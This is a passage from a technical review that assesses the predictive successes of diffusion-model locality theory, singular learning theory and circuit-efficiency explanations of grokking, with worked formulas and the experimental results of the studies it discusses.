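Very different networks can have the same average loss. From the same noise, one network might generate a shirt and another a pair of trousers, yet both could remove noise equally well on average. Errors can also cancel in an average, whereas a predicted image has to be right in thousands of places. The copying formula has the lowest possible training loss but predicts individual images poorly, matching those of the CIFAR-10 ResNet with an r² of only 0.42.

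The networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often produced the same faults from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs have formed elsewhere. Engineers already knew that diffusion models draw extra limbs, so the theory explains that tendency after the fact, but predicting which samples will have them is new.

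The formula takes a lot of computation because it includes the entire training set. Using all of CIFAR-10 would require comparing each pixel with about 51 million patches at every step. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) starts from the formula and looks for a simpler theory that would depend on the data through only a few parameters.

### Networks with attention

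Self-attention layers let distant parts of an image influence one another directly, which violates the locality assumption. Kamb and Ganguli tested a public UNet with such layers, using the patch sizes they had measured on the ResNet, and obtained the 0.77 in the table. In the largest group of pictures, the network produced a recognisable object where the formula produced a similar but jumbled arrangement of colours and textures.

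*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) reports a closer match early in training. Hunt and colleagues tested UNets with attention and diffusion transformers, each trained on 10,000 images from one of four datasets. The median r² was between 0.85 and 0.94 after 30 passes through the data, and between 0.80 and 0.92 after 400. They warn that this drop understates how much the images had changed. The networks' outputs had shifted from patch mosaics towards coherent objects, which the local formula can't produce reliably.

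They also removed the need to measure patch sizes on the network by setting aside about 2,000 training images and choosing the patch size that let the formula clean up those images best. They still chose between the two local formulas partly by comparing them with the networks, since the version with both limits worked better on CIFAR-10.

Their theory explains why the best patch shrinks. If a patch contains enough information to identify the training image it came from, the formula copies that image. Picking out one image from D takes ln D nats of information, or about 9.2 for 10,000 images. When noise is strong, each pixel supplies information in proportion to 1/σ², where σ² is the ratio of noise to signal, so a patch L pixels wide supplies about L²/σ². Setting the two equal gives

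L ∝ σ √(ln D)

The largest safe patch therefore shrinks as the noise fades. It grows very slowly with the dataset, and would be only 1.4 times as wide for 100 million images as for 10,000. In one demonstration at σ = 1, a patch 7 pixels wide worked best on an unseen image. With a 15-pixel patch, the formula restored a training image perfectly but did badly on the unseen one.

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trace locality to the images rather than to convolution. Nearby pixels are strongly correlated, so a good denoiser of any design estimates each pixel mostly from those around it. This fits the results for transformers, whose design doesn't restrict them to nearby pixels.

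### A linear filter as a rival

Copying is a weak baseline, because everyone already knew that these networks don't simply copy. Niedoba and colleagues used a harder one, the Wiener filter, which is the best linear method of removing noise and requires only the average image and the covariances between pixels. They compared several formulas with NCSN++, a high-quality public network that includes attention. For CIFAR-10, they found:

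| Method | r² | Mean squared error × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score (copying) | −0.14 | 17.90 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, both limits | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Niedoba and colleagues, tuned | 0.76 | 3.70 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 |

The linear filter beat Kamb and Ganguli's formula on both measures, so on CIFAR-10 an r² of around 0.7 may reflect little more than broad areas of colour. The better patch methods had a lower squared error than the filter, but Niedoba and colleagues tuned theirs to the outputs of another trained network. None of the formulas was nearly as accurate as the second network.

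These values aren't directly comparable with Kamb and Ganguli's, because the networks differ and a negative r² suggests that the two teams defined the measure differently. Niedoba and colleagues also had a competing method to promote. Given the linear filter's results, though, the 0.77 for the network with attention is still much less impressive than the results above 0.9 for purely convolutional networks.

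### Changes that patch size doesn't explain

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither locality nor the statistics of the data can explain what a diffusion model generates. They trained variants of a UNet on the same 1,000 faces and started each from the same noise. The standard version, with three pooling layers (which shrink the image), generated new, fairly realistic faces. With four pooling layers it mostly copied training images, and with two the faces were badly distorted. Reducing the number of channels (the network's width) blurred the pictures. Replacing the border of zeros with one that wraps around made the network insensitive to position.

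The variants were trained on the same data, so data statistics alone can't explain the differences between them. Parts of this result support Kamb and Ganguli's theory, in which larger patches lead to copying and the treatment of borders matters. The blurred faces are a problem for the theory, because the network that produced them could draw on an area the same size as the standard network's but had too few channels to produce the same result. The formula assumes that a network reaches the best score its locality and equivariance allow, which a small network may be unable to do.

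Levine and Weiss also proved what some simpler designs generate. A linear network, for example, produces a bell-curve distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data, regardless of the data's other properties. They tested this by training a second linear network on images generated by the first, and the two produced very similar images from the same noise. They offer no comparable formula for real UNets, and their evidence for those is a visual comparison of images from networks trained on a very small dataset. Their experiments show that the theory must also account for a network's capacity, which it does not yet do.

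### Answers to the five questions

1. Nobody could have known the picture that a given sample of noise would produce, and Kamb and Ganguli derived their formula from the training loss and two known properties of convolution. The predictions are therefore use-novel apart from the patch sizes, although the same paper reports the theory and the test. The account of extra limbs is a retrodiction.

2. The formula needs all the training images and the treatment of borders. Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size for each step on the trained networks, while Hunt and colleagues chose it using held-out images.

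3. The target was input-output behaviour, the picture that a network returns for a particular sample of noise.

4. The original networks were small and drew pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. Later tests included transformers and larger UNets, still on small images. None of them involved a commercial generator that draws from written descriptions.

5. For convolutional networks with the usual borders, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96. It was 0.77 for a network with attention, and Niedoba and colleagues' independent implementation reached 0.66 on a stronger one, below a linear filter.

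## Singular learning theory: predicting when a network changes its solution

On many tasks, a network settles on one solution for a while and later moves to a different one. Kamb and Ganguli's formula does not cover this change, because it assumes that a network reaches the single best solution its design allows. Singular learning theory has a formula that predicts when the change should happen. This formula is a theorem about Bayesian statistics, and it is still unclear how far it applies to networks trained by gradient descent.

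### Why counting weights fails

Doubling the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the function the network computes. Neither does swapping two neurons in a layer along with their weights, or changing the weights going into a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Statisticians call a model singular if more than one setting of its weights gives the best fit, or if the loss has no curvature in some direction at the best weights.

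The classical formulas, which assume a single bowl-shaped minimum, give a model with d weights a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n for n examples. For a network with a million weights trained on a million examples, the penalty would be 6.9 nats per example, equal to the loss of a model that guesses at random among 1,000 classes. By that measure, hardly any large network would be worth using. Sumio Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, λ is smaller than d/2 whenever the best weights form a curve or a surface.

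The definition uses a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is often 1. The local learning coefficient (LLC) has the same definition but counts only the weights near one particular solution. Four losses with two weights, u and v, show how it works:

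| Loss near the minimum | Shape of the low-loss region | λ | Shrinkage when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | disc | 1 | 100 times |
| u² + v⁴ | long oval | ¾ | about 32 times |
| (u + v)² | strip | ½ | 10 times |
| u²v² | cross | ½, with m = 2 | less than 10 times |

Only the disc matches the classical value of d/2 = 1. If a solution has a low λ, its weights can change in many ways without increasing the loss much.

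### When the favoured solution should switch

In Bayesian statistics, each setting of the weights has a probability proportional to e^(−nL), multiplied by a prior that was fixed before seeing the data. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. To compare two solutions, add up the probability of all the weights near each one. Weights whose loss exceeds the local minimum by much more than 1/n contribute little, and the rest fill a volume of about n^(−λ). The total is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is the free energy:

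F ≈ nL + λ log n

The solution with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. Watanabe's full formula also contains −(m − 1) log log n and a remainder that does not grow with n.

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 20, and a complex one has λ = 50 and a loss that is lower by 0.02. The complex solution gains 0.02n from its better fit and pays an extra 30 log n for its complexity:

| Examples | Gain from better fit | Cost of complexity | Favoured solution |
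|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 207 | simple |
| 10,000 | 200 | 276 | simple |
| 14,400 | 288 | 287 | about equal |
| 20,000 | 400 | 297 | complex |

The switch is abrupt. At 14,000 examples the odds favor the simple solution by about 600 to 1, and at 14,800 they favor the complex one by about 2,800 to 1. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable at any sample size.

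In this formula the number of examples, n, grows, whereas engineers usually keep the dataset fixed and increase the number of training steps. Researchers who apply the theory to training treat the number of steps as analogous to n, but the theorem does not cover this use.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of network, such as deep linear ones. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds on λ for a broader class, which could show that an estimate is too high. Researchers have to estimate the LLC for anything like a language model.

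The usual estimator, by Lau and colleagues, starts from the trained weights w* and lets them wander. A sampling program repeatedly takes a gradient step, adds random noise and pulls the weights gently back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the wandering − loss at w*)

where β controls how strongly the sampler prefers low losses. The formula follows from the volume law. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, the number of weights with an excess loss of exactly ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler's preference multiplies this by e^(−nβε), and the average of ε under the product is λ/(nβ). With nβ = 100, an average rise of 0.2 gives an estimate of 20.

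### From a pentagon to a hexagon

The cleanest test used a network small enough for its coefficients to be calculated by hand. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that squeezes six features into two numbers and then tries to restore them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Only one of the six features is active at a time, and W maps each feature to an arrow in a plane. In a good solution, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The network represents all six features if the polygon is a hexagon, but only five if it is a pentagon.

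The network has 18 weights and biases. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so the data can fix 17 of these numbers, and the hexagon has λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the arrow and bias of the ignored feature (three numbers) can vary a little without any effect, so λ = 14/2 = 7. Chen and colleagues calculated:

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
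| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The second solution is as complex as the hexagon and fits worse, so judging by the leading terms alone, it should lose to the hexagon at every sample size. The pentagon should beat the hexagon at small sample sizes and lose to it at larger ones. Since the probability model uses half the squared error, the leading terms put that switch at about 1,010 examples. This estimate is sensitive to the remainders, and a difference of only 3 nats in them would move it to about 1,340.

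Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior at different sample sizes and found the main transition that the theory predicts. This is an advance prediction in the sense of use-novelty, because Watanabe's formula was years old and the values of λ came from algebra. However, Chen and colleagues calculated coefficients for the polygons that had appeared most often in their samples.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by gradient descent. The loss fell in sudden steps, as it had in earlier studies, and the estimated LLC jumped upwards at each step. They call the two curves "opposing staircases", and suggest that a Bayesian transition underlies each jump during training. This interpretation came after the results, and Saxe and colleagues' work on deep linear networks offers a rival explanation that needs no Bayesian reasoning. In those networks, gradient descent learns one mode after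 another, so the loss falls and the complexity rises.

Neither staircase gives the time of the next step. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a rule from chemistry in which the time to a transition depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 small networks trained on modular addition, 168 showed grokking, and their transition times had a consistent but weak relationship with the change in free energy. For 60 toy models of superposition, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. In chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which Lakkapragada did not measure, so these results are stronger evidence against the rule than against Watanabe's formula.

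### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC in two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression, where each input lists pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and the network must infer the rule to complete the last pair. The researchers divided training into stages at the points where the estimated LLC briefly stopped changing, then looked for changes in what the networks did.

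The language model went through five stages. It first learned which word tends to follow which, then common longer phrases, and then formed induction heads, which continue phrases that appeared earlier in the text. The regression model began with one answer for every input, then learned to infer the rule, and finally specialised in the kinds of input used in training. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages. In the regression model, the simpler measures of curvature that Hoogland and colleagues tried did not show the same clear boundaries between stages.

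These interpretations all came after the fact. Researchers located the stage boundaries from the LLC curve, but nobody derived from the theory what would happen at each one, and anyone with enough measurements to choose from can find some change near most of them. The LLC also fell during some stages. If a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the leading terms favour it at every sample size, so they can't explain why the network reached it late.

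The theory explains more specifically why a solution can appear and then vanish. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a limited set of linear rules. With an intermediate number of rules, the networks first behaved like ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule, and then specialised in the rules from training. The free energy explains this change if the general solution is simpler and the specialised one fits better. Carroll and colleagues report that their LLC estimates support this explanation. The explanation came after the observation, but the estimates still tested it, because the specialised solution could have turned out to be simpler.

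### Choosing data to produce a structure

A stronger test is to use the theory to change what a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) chose an internal structure and then computed how to change the training data to produce it.

They rely on susceptibilities. In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a small outside influence, such as a magnet to a weak field. Here it measures how some property φ of the network, averaged over the weights that the sampler visits, responds to a little more of one training example. Adding a small amount h of example x changes the loss from L to L + h(ℓₓ − L), where ℓₓ is the loss on that example alone. The sampler visits weights with a probability proportional to e^(−nβL), apart from the pull towards w*. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to h and dividing by nβ gives

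χₓ = −covariance of φ and (ℓₓ − L)

If φ tends to be high among the sampled weights where example x has a low loss, adding more of x raises φ. One set of samples is therefore enough to estimate this effect for every example, without retraining.

For small changes the effects add up. Let Δh list the changes to the data, Δμ the resulting changes in several properties, and χ the table of susceptibilities. Then

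Δμ = χ Δh, so Δh = χ⁺ Δμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest change to the data that has the desired effect. The data and the structure are then linked in both directions, provided that the changes are small and that gradient descent favours the same solutions as the posterior. Wang and Murfet call the second condition "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

Their first experiment used the same 3-million-weight design as Hoogland and colleagues. Earlier work had found that the second-strongest pattern in χ links repeated phrases to the attention heads that continue them. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the tokens most relevant to this pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four networks for each setting. With a factor of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a factor of 4, they formed earlier, and a network often had three of them instead of the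 usual one or two. Both effects were in the predicted direction, but anyone who knew what induction heads do could have guessed that direction. The calculation took about 500 times as much computation as training the original model.

### Two rules for matching brackets

The second experiment, whose outcome was less obvious, used a task that Li and colleagues had designed. A transformer reads up to 40 brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested. They excluded all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", from the training data. Two rules then fit the data perfectly. Nested checks the order, and Equal-Count only compares the totals. Researchers can tell which rule a network has learned by testing it on the excluded strings, which Nested rejects and Equal-Count accepts.

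Both rules reach zero training loss, so only their LLCs matter when comparing their free energies. Wang and Murfet wanted to raise the LLC of one rule relative to the other. Under simplifying assumptions, the best change to the data is proportional to the difference between an example's susceptibilities for the two rules. They estimated the susceptibilities of 1,024 examples on 30 trained networks and looked for the examples whose susceptibilities differed most between networks that had clearly learned one rule and those that had clearly learned the other.

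Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". The theory predicted that adding them would make Nested more complex and so favour Equal-Count. "Almost equal" strings have totals that differ by two and mostly have more closing than opening brackets as one reads along. These should make Equal-Count more complex and favour Nested. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each kind, put them in place of ordinary incorrect strings, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

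| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Nested rises | Nested rises, Equal-Count barely changes | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Equal-Count rises | falls for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings added, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as the calculation had implied. This is the theory's most impressive result on networks trained by gradient descent. It is surprising because a teacher might well use such near misses to help a pupil learn nesting. The added strings also had the same correct label under both rules, so their labels did not favor either rule.

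The other intervention moved accuracy in the predicted direction, but the LLCs did not change as predicted. The LLC of Equal-Count fell when it should have risen, and Nested gained only because its LLC fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a calculation based on small changes. They removed 67,100 of the 100,000 original incorrect strings in this intervention, compared with 36,600 in the first.

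The method needed trained networks that already used each rule, so it could not have guided the first training run. Wang and Murfet also compared their datasets only with the original one, so the experiment doesn't show that using susceptibilities to choose examples works better than a researcher's informed guess.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) made a similar prediction for a 15-million-weight transformer that learned to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied squares form a path from bottom to top. The susceptibilities implied that grids drawn with a lower probability of occupation would make this property easier to learn. Hitchcock and colleagues retrained the network with more of these grids, and it learned faster. The prediction preceded the retraining but concerned only the direction of the effect.

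### What the sampler measures

All the tests above except the polygon calculation depend on estimated LLCs. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one critic of singular learning theory doubts that the estimator comes close to the true coefficient.

Checks on simple models justify some of this doubt. For a linear network that passes 100 inputs through r hidden neurons, λ is exactly r(200 − r)/2. Lakkapragada's estimates followed a curve of this shape, but with coefficients 13–14% too small. For polynomials of degree d, λ should be about d/2, but the estimates were lower. A likely cause is that x¹⁰⁰ is practically zero for x between −0.5 and 0.5, so the sampler can't distinguish a nearly flat direction from a perfectly flat one. Lakkapragada's explanation, that different polynomials can agree when the inputs are confined to a short interval, cannot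 be right because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

A formula from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, makes the problem precise. If the loss is a bowl with curvature μᵢ in direction i, the estimator returns

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ/(nβμᵢ + γ)

where γ is the strength of the pull back towards the trained weights. With the settings that Wang and Murfet used for their language model, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction with curvature 1,000 adds 0.495, one with curvature 10 adds 0.25, and one with curvature 0.1 adds 0.005. In the definition of λ, each of them counts as ½. The estimator therefore counts directions that are steeper than a threshold, and the researcher's settings determine the threshold.

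Ji and colleagues examined Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, at 154 points during its training. On a bracket-completion task, they identified 26 of its 144 components as a circuit by removing or replacing their outputs, before measuring the geometry. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When they added a pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little besides the pull. When they instead confined the samples to weights that preserved the predictions, the loss was almost exactly a quadratic bowl. They found no setting at which the count of steep directions levelled off. The count kept growing as roughly the 0.6 power of the sampler's settings, so they had no single value to report as λ.

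Still, at the end of training, a component's estimated LLC had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing it. On ordinary text containing brackets, where nobody had identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But replacing the component's importance with the typical trajectory across the model gave nearly the same value, 0.50, so most of the correlation came from a trend shared by all components.

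Supporters can answer that a measure may be useful even if it depends on its settings. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues acknowledge in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) that nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so they looked for an independent check. They proved that in an efficient code for a dataset, the length of the model's description grows as λ log n. A model with a higher LLC should therefore be harder to compress. This was generally true of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship between LLC and compressibility was linear over much of training.

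The theory correctly predicted the direction of this relationship in large models. However, rounding the weights is also a way of moving them slightly and seeing how much the loss rises, so a plain count of steep directions would probably correlate with compressibility too. The result therefore supports using the estimate as a measure of complexity, but does not show that the estimate equals λ.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian

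Because gradient descent follows a single path, it may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) lists the restriction to Bayesian methods as one of the theory's limitations. *Math for AI safety* describes whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects as a central open question.

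In the forum exchange, a defender of the theory accepts the distinction but expects the posterior probabilities of different regions to determine, to a significant degree, where training runs end up, even if individual runs don't behave like Bayesian samples. The bracket experiment is the best evidence for this so far, because changing the LLCs changed how many of 100 networks learned each rule. But the experiment covered only one small task, and its result also fits a looser principle that gradient descent tends to find whichever rule is easier to represent.

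The critics also raise a problem that would remain even if networks were perfectly Bayesian. A low λ means that a function is simple for a particular network, but the theory does not explain why such functions should suit real data. The defender largely agrees, saying the theory shows that a very large model need not generalise poorly but does not explain why it generalises well.

### Terms that the formula leaves out

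The free energy formula becomes accurate as the number of training examples, n, grows, but modern networks often have more weights than examples. One critic in the exchange guesses that networks generalise correctly long before n is large enough for the terms in L and λ to outweigh the remainder.

A bowl-shaped direction shows why this is plausible. Its exact penalty is ½ log(nμ) plus a constant, where μ is the curvature. Multiplying μ by 10,000 adds 4.6 nats, the same as multiplying n by 10,000, but the leading term contains only n. In the example above, the complex solution's λ is higher by 30, which corresponds to 60 extra directions of this kind. If the penalty for each were 1.7 nats larger than the formula gives, the excess would total about 100 nats, and the switch would come at about 19,800 examples instead of 14,400.

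The defender replies that physicists and statisticians use such expansions successfully far from the limit, that Watanabe's textbooks contain examples at modest sample sizes, and that only experiments can show where the formula holds. The critic answers that one can also estimate the neglected terms or solve special cases. For example, if a learner accepts every set of weights whose outputs fall within a fixed tolerance of the labels, the acceptable weights fill a solid region, λ is zero, and the formula can't distinguish between solutions.

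The critic is right that the burden of proof is on the theory here, since the toy model's predicted switch moves by a third when the remainders differ by 3 nats. The theory's predictions are more reliable about direction than about timing. In the bracket task the training losses are equal, so a large enough change in one rule's LLC should change which rule is favored, even if the remainders are unknown.

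### Answers to the five questions

1. Researchers had already seen sudden drops in loss, stages of training and temporary solutions, so the theory's account of these is a retrodiction. The transition in the posterior of the toy model and the effects of altered training data were advance predictions, although in each case the same paper reports the prediction and the test.

2. For the toy model, Chen and colleagues calculated λ from the network's design and the data. Everyone else estimated LLCs or susceptibilities from trained networks, with sampler settings that they had to choose. Wang and Murfet also needed trained examples of both bracket rules.

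3. The main target was internal structure: polygons, attention heads and the choice between two algorithms. The bracket experiment also predicted input-output behaviour, since the two rules give opposite answers on the strings left out of training.

4. The networks in the successful interventions had at most 15 million weights. Researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to models with up to 9 billion, but the experiments on Pythia described above did not predict when a model would change its solution.

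5. Most of the matches are in direction only. In the strongest, all 100 retrained networks learned the predicted rule, while one of the two predictions about LLCs in that experiment failed. Much of the work comes from an overlapping group of researchers at the organisation Timaeus and the University of Melbourne. Ji and colleagues, who are independent of that group, found a partial link between geometry and circuits and serious problems with the standard estimator.

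## Circuit efficiency: predicting new forms of grokking

Some networks memorise their training examples first and learn the general rule much later. Singular learning theory explains this change by comparing the LLCs of the two solutions. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) compared the size of the weights each solution needs, which is easier to measure. From this they predicted two kinds of behaviour that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

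### A late jump in test accuracy

Power and colleagues discovered grokking in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. A network that groks reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples early, does badly on the test examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly improves on them. This was surprising because researchers expected a network to change little once its training loss was low.

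The standard example is addition modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must return their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can train on some of them and test on all the rest. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the questions. Its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data and then rose to nearly 100%.

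They then worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as a position on a circle and addition as rotation:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is a frequency. It does the same for b.
2. The attention and neuron layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
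3. The output layer gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

The network adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the answer eight places away scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of the circle. With all five at equal strength, the correct answer scores 5 and the other scores 1.4.

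Nanda and colleagues checked this by editing the network. Keeping only the parts of the output at the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the corresponding directions from the neuron layer raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

The same measurements showed that the circuit forms gradually. The network memorised its training data in the first 1,400 passes and built the circuit between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay then removed the memorised answers. These measurements describe a change that had already happened, and Nanda and colleagues say they had no way to predict when it would come. The circuit is not universal either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings lead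 to different mechanisms.

### Why weight decay prefers one circuit

Varma and colleagues assume that two kinds of circuit can answer the training questions. A memorising circuit stores each answer, and a generalising circuit computes it. Both contribute to the logits, which are the network's scores for the possible answers before it converts them to probabilities. Once every training answer is correct, larger logits always reduce the loss because they raise the probabilities of the correct answers. But larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. The circuit that produces larger logits from the same weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is more efficient.

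A simplified model shows how the two circuits divide the work. Let P be the weight norm that a circuit needs to produce a logit of 1. In a plain ReLU network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a logit of w needs a norm of w^(1/κ)P. Weight decay penalises the square of the norm:

penalty ∝ w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M²

where G stands for the generalising circuit and M for the memorising one. On the training data, the rest of the loss depends only on the total, w_G + w_M, so the penalty alone determines the split. If κ is below 2, the smallest penalty for a given total is at

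w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

With κ = 1.2 the exponent is 3, so a generalising circuit that needs half the norm of the memorising circuit produces eight times its logit. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit produces the entire logit.

For grokking to occur, the generalising circuit must also be slower to learn. The network then memorises first, and the later shift to the more efficient circuit raises test accuracy. Varma and colleagues reproduced this sequence in a simulation with two adjustable circuits. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell. When they made both circuits equally fast to learn, it fell without delay.

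### From efficiency to a critical dataset size

The first prediction is that a memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit's efficiency stays constant. When an example is added, the generalising circuit already gives the right answer, so it needs no extra weight, but the memorising circuit usually has to store something new.

Suppose that, for a certain logit, the generalising circuit needs a squared norm of 900 and the memorising circuit needs 0.6 per example. The memorising circuit is more efficient with 1,000 examples, where it needs 600, but less efficient with 3,000, where it needs 1,800. The two circuits need the same squared norm at 1,500 examples, which is the critical dataset size.

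The second prediction concerns a network that has already grokked and is then trained further on fewer examples than the critical size. Memorising is more efficient on a dataset this small, so the network should go back to memorising, even though the rule it has learned works perfectly. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking and predicted that final test accuracy would drop sharply as the size of the new dataset falls below the critical size.

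They also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect where the drop occurs. Stronger weight decay multiplies both parts of the penalty by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio w_G / w_M.

The fourth prediction concerns datasets close to the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. If the network mixes them, test accuracy should rise late but only to a middling level, which Varma and colleagues called semi-grokking. If one circuit takes over completely, the network should either grok or not. The theory allows either mixing or a complete takeover, depending on κ in the simplified model. Taken literally, that model points to a takeover, because this transformer multiplies its input by more than two weight matrices in a row.

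### Tests on addition modulo 113

All four main tests used one-layer transformers of width 128. To measure the efficiency of memorising, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which leave nothing to generalise. To measure the efficiency of generalising, they used large training sets and kept only networks in which the trigonometric circuit supplied over 95% of the size of the logits. Memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce a given logit as the dataset grew, but generalising networks did not. The result for memorising networks is close to inevitable, since a network needs more storage for more random answers. The results also varied considerably between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

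Ungrokking was a harder test. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions until they answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small subset, which contained no new questions and nothing that contradicted the rule. When the subset was small enough, the networks still lost the rule. Their accuracy fell to almost zero on the questions they no longer saw but stayed perfect on the subset. Final accuracy on the unseen questions dropped sharply as the subset size decreased, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided.

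This differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network usually loses an old skill while training on new examples. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and the algebra of permutations. Accuracy fell on many of them, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the threshold again did not depend on weight decay.

Semi-grokking was much rarer. Varma and colleagues trained networks from random weights on 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, with 10 seeds for each. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and in one of them test accuracy settled at 83%. Many others paused at a middling test accuracy before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached 55% after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. They guess that many of the semi-grokking runs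 would also have reached full accuracy with more training.

The tests also cast doubt on the idea of a single critical size. Networks that started from a grokked solution ended at about 70% accuracy with 800–1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the path of training affect which circuits the network learns.

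### How much the predictions count for

Varma and colleagues write that no other explanation they know of has made and confirmed "such surprising advance predictions". Ungrokking justifies much of this claim, because either of the theory's predictions about it could easily have failed. Few people would expect a network to unlearn a perfect rule because someone removed correct examples, and the theory also predicted that the threshold would not change with weight decay.

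Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory, because its absence would not have counted against the theory and the researchers searched the range of dataset sizes where they thought it most likely. They also could not calculate the critical dataset size from the theory, so they had to find it by experiment. Davies and colleagues had already described grokking as competition between a fast solution and a slower one that training favours. Varma and colleagues added a measure of that preference and its dependence on the amount of data.

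The comparison with rival theories dates from 2023, and other theories have since produced predictions. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), for example, attributes grokking to a uniformity that weight decay produces in the network. From this it derives the prediction that the structure of the training set limits the accuracy grokking can reach, and it confirms the prediction with specially designed datasets.

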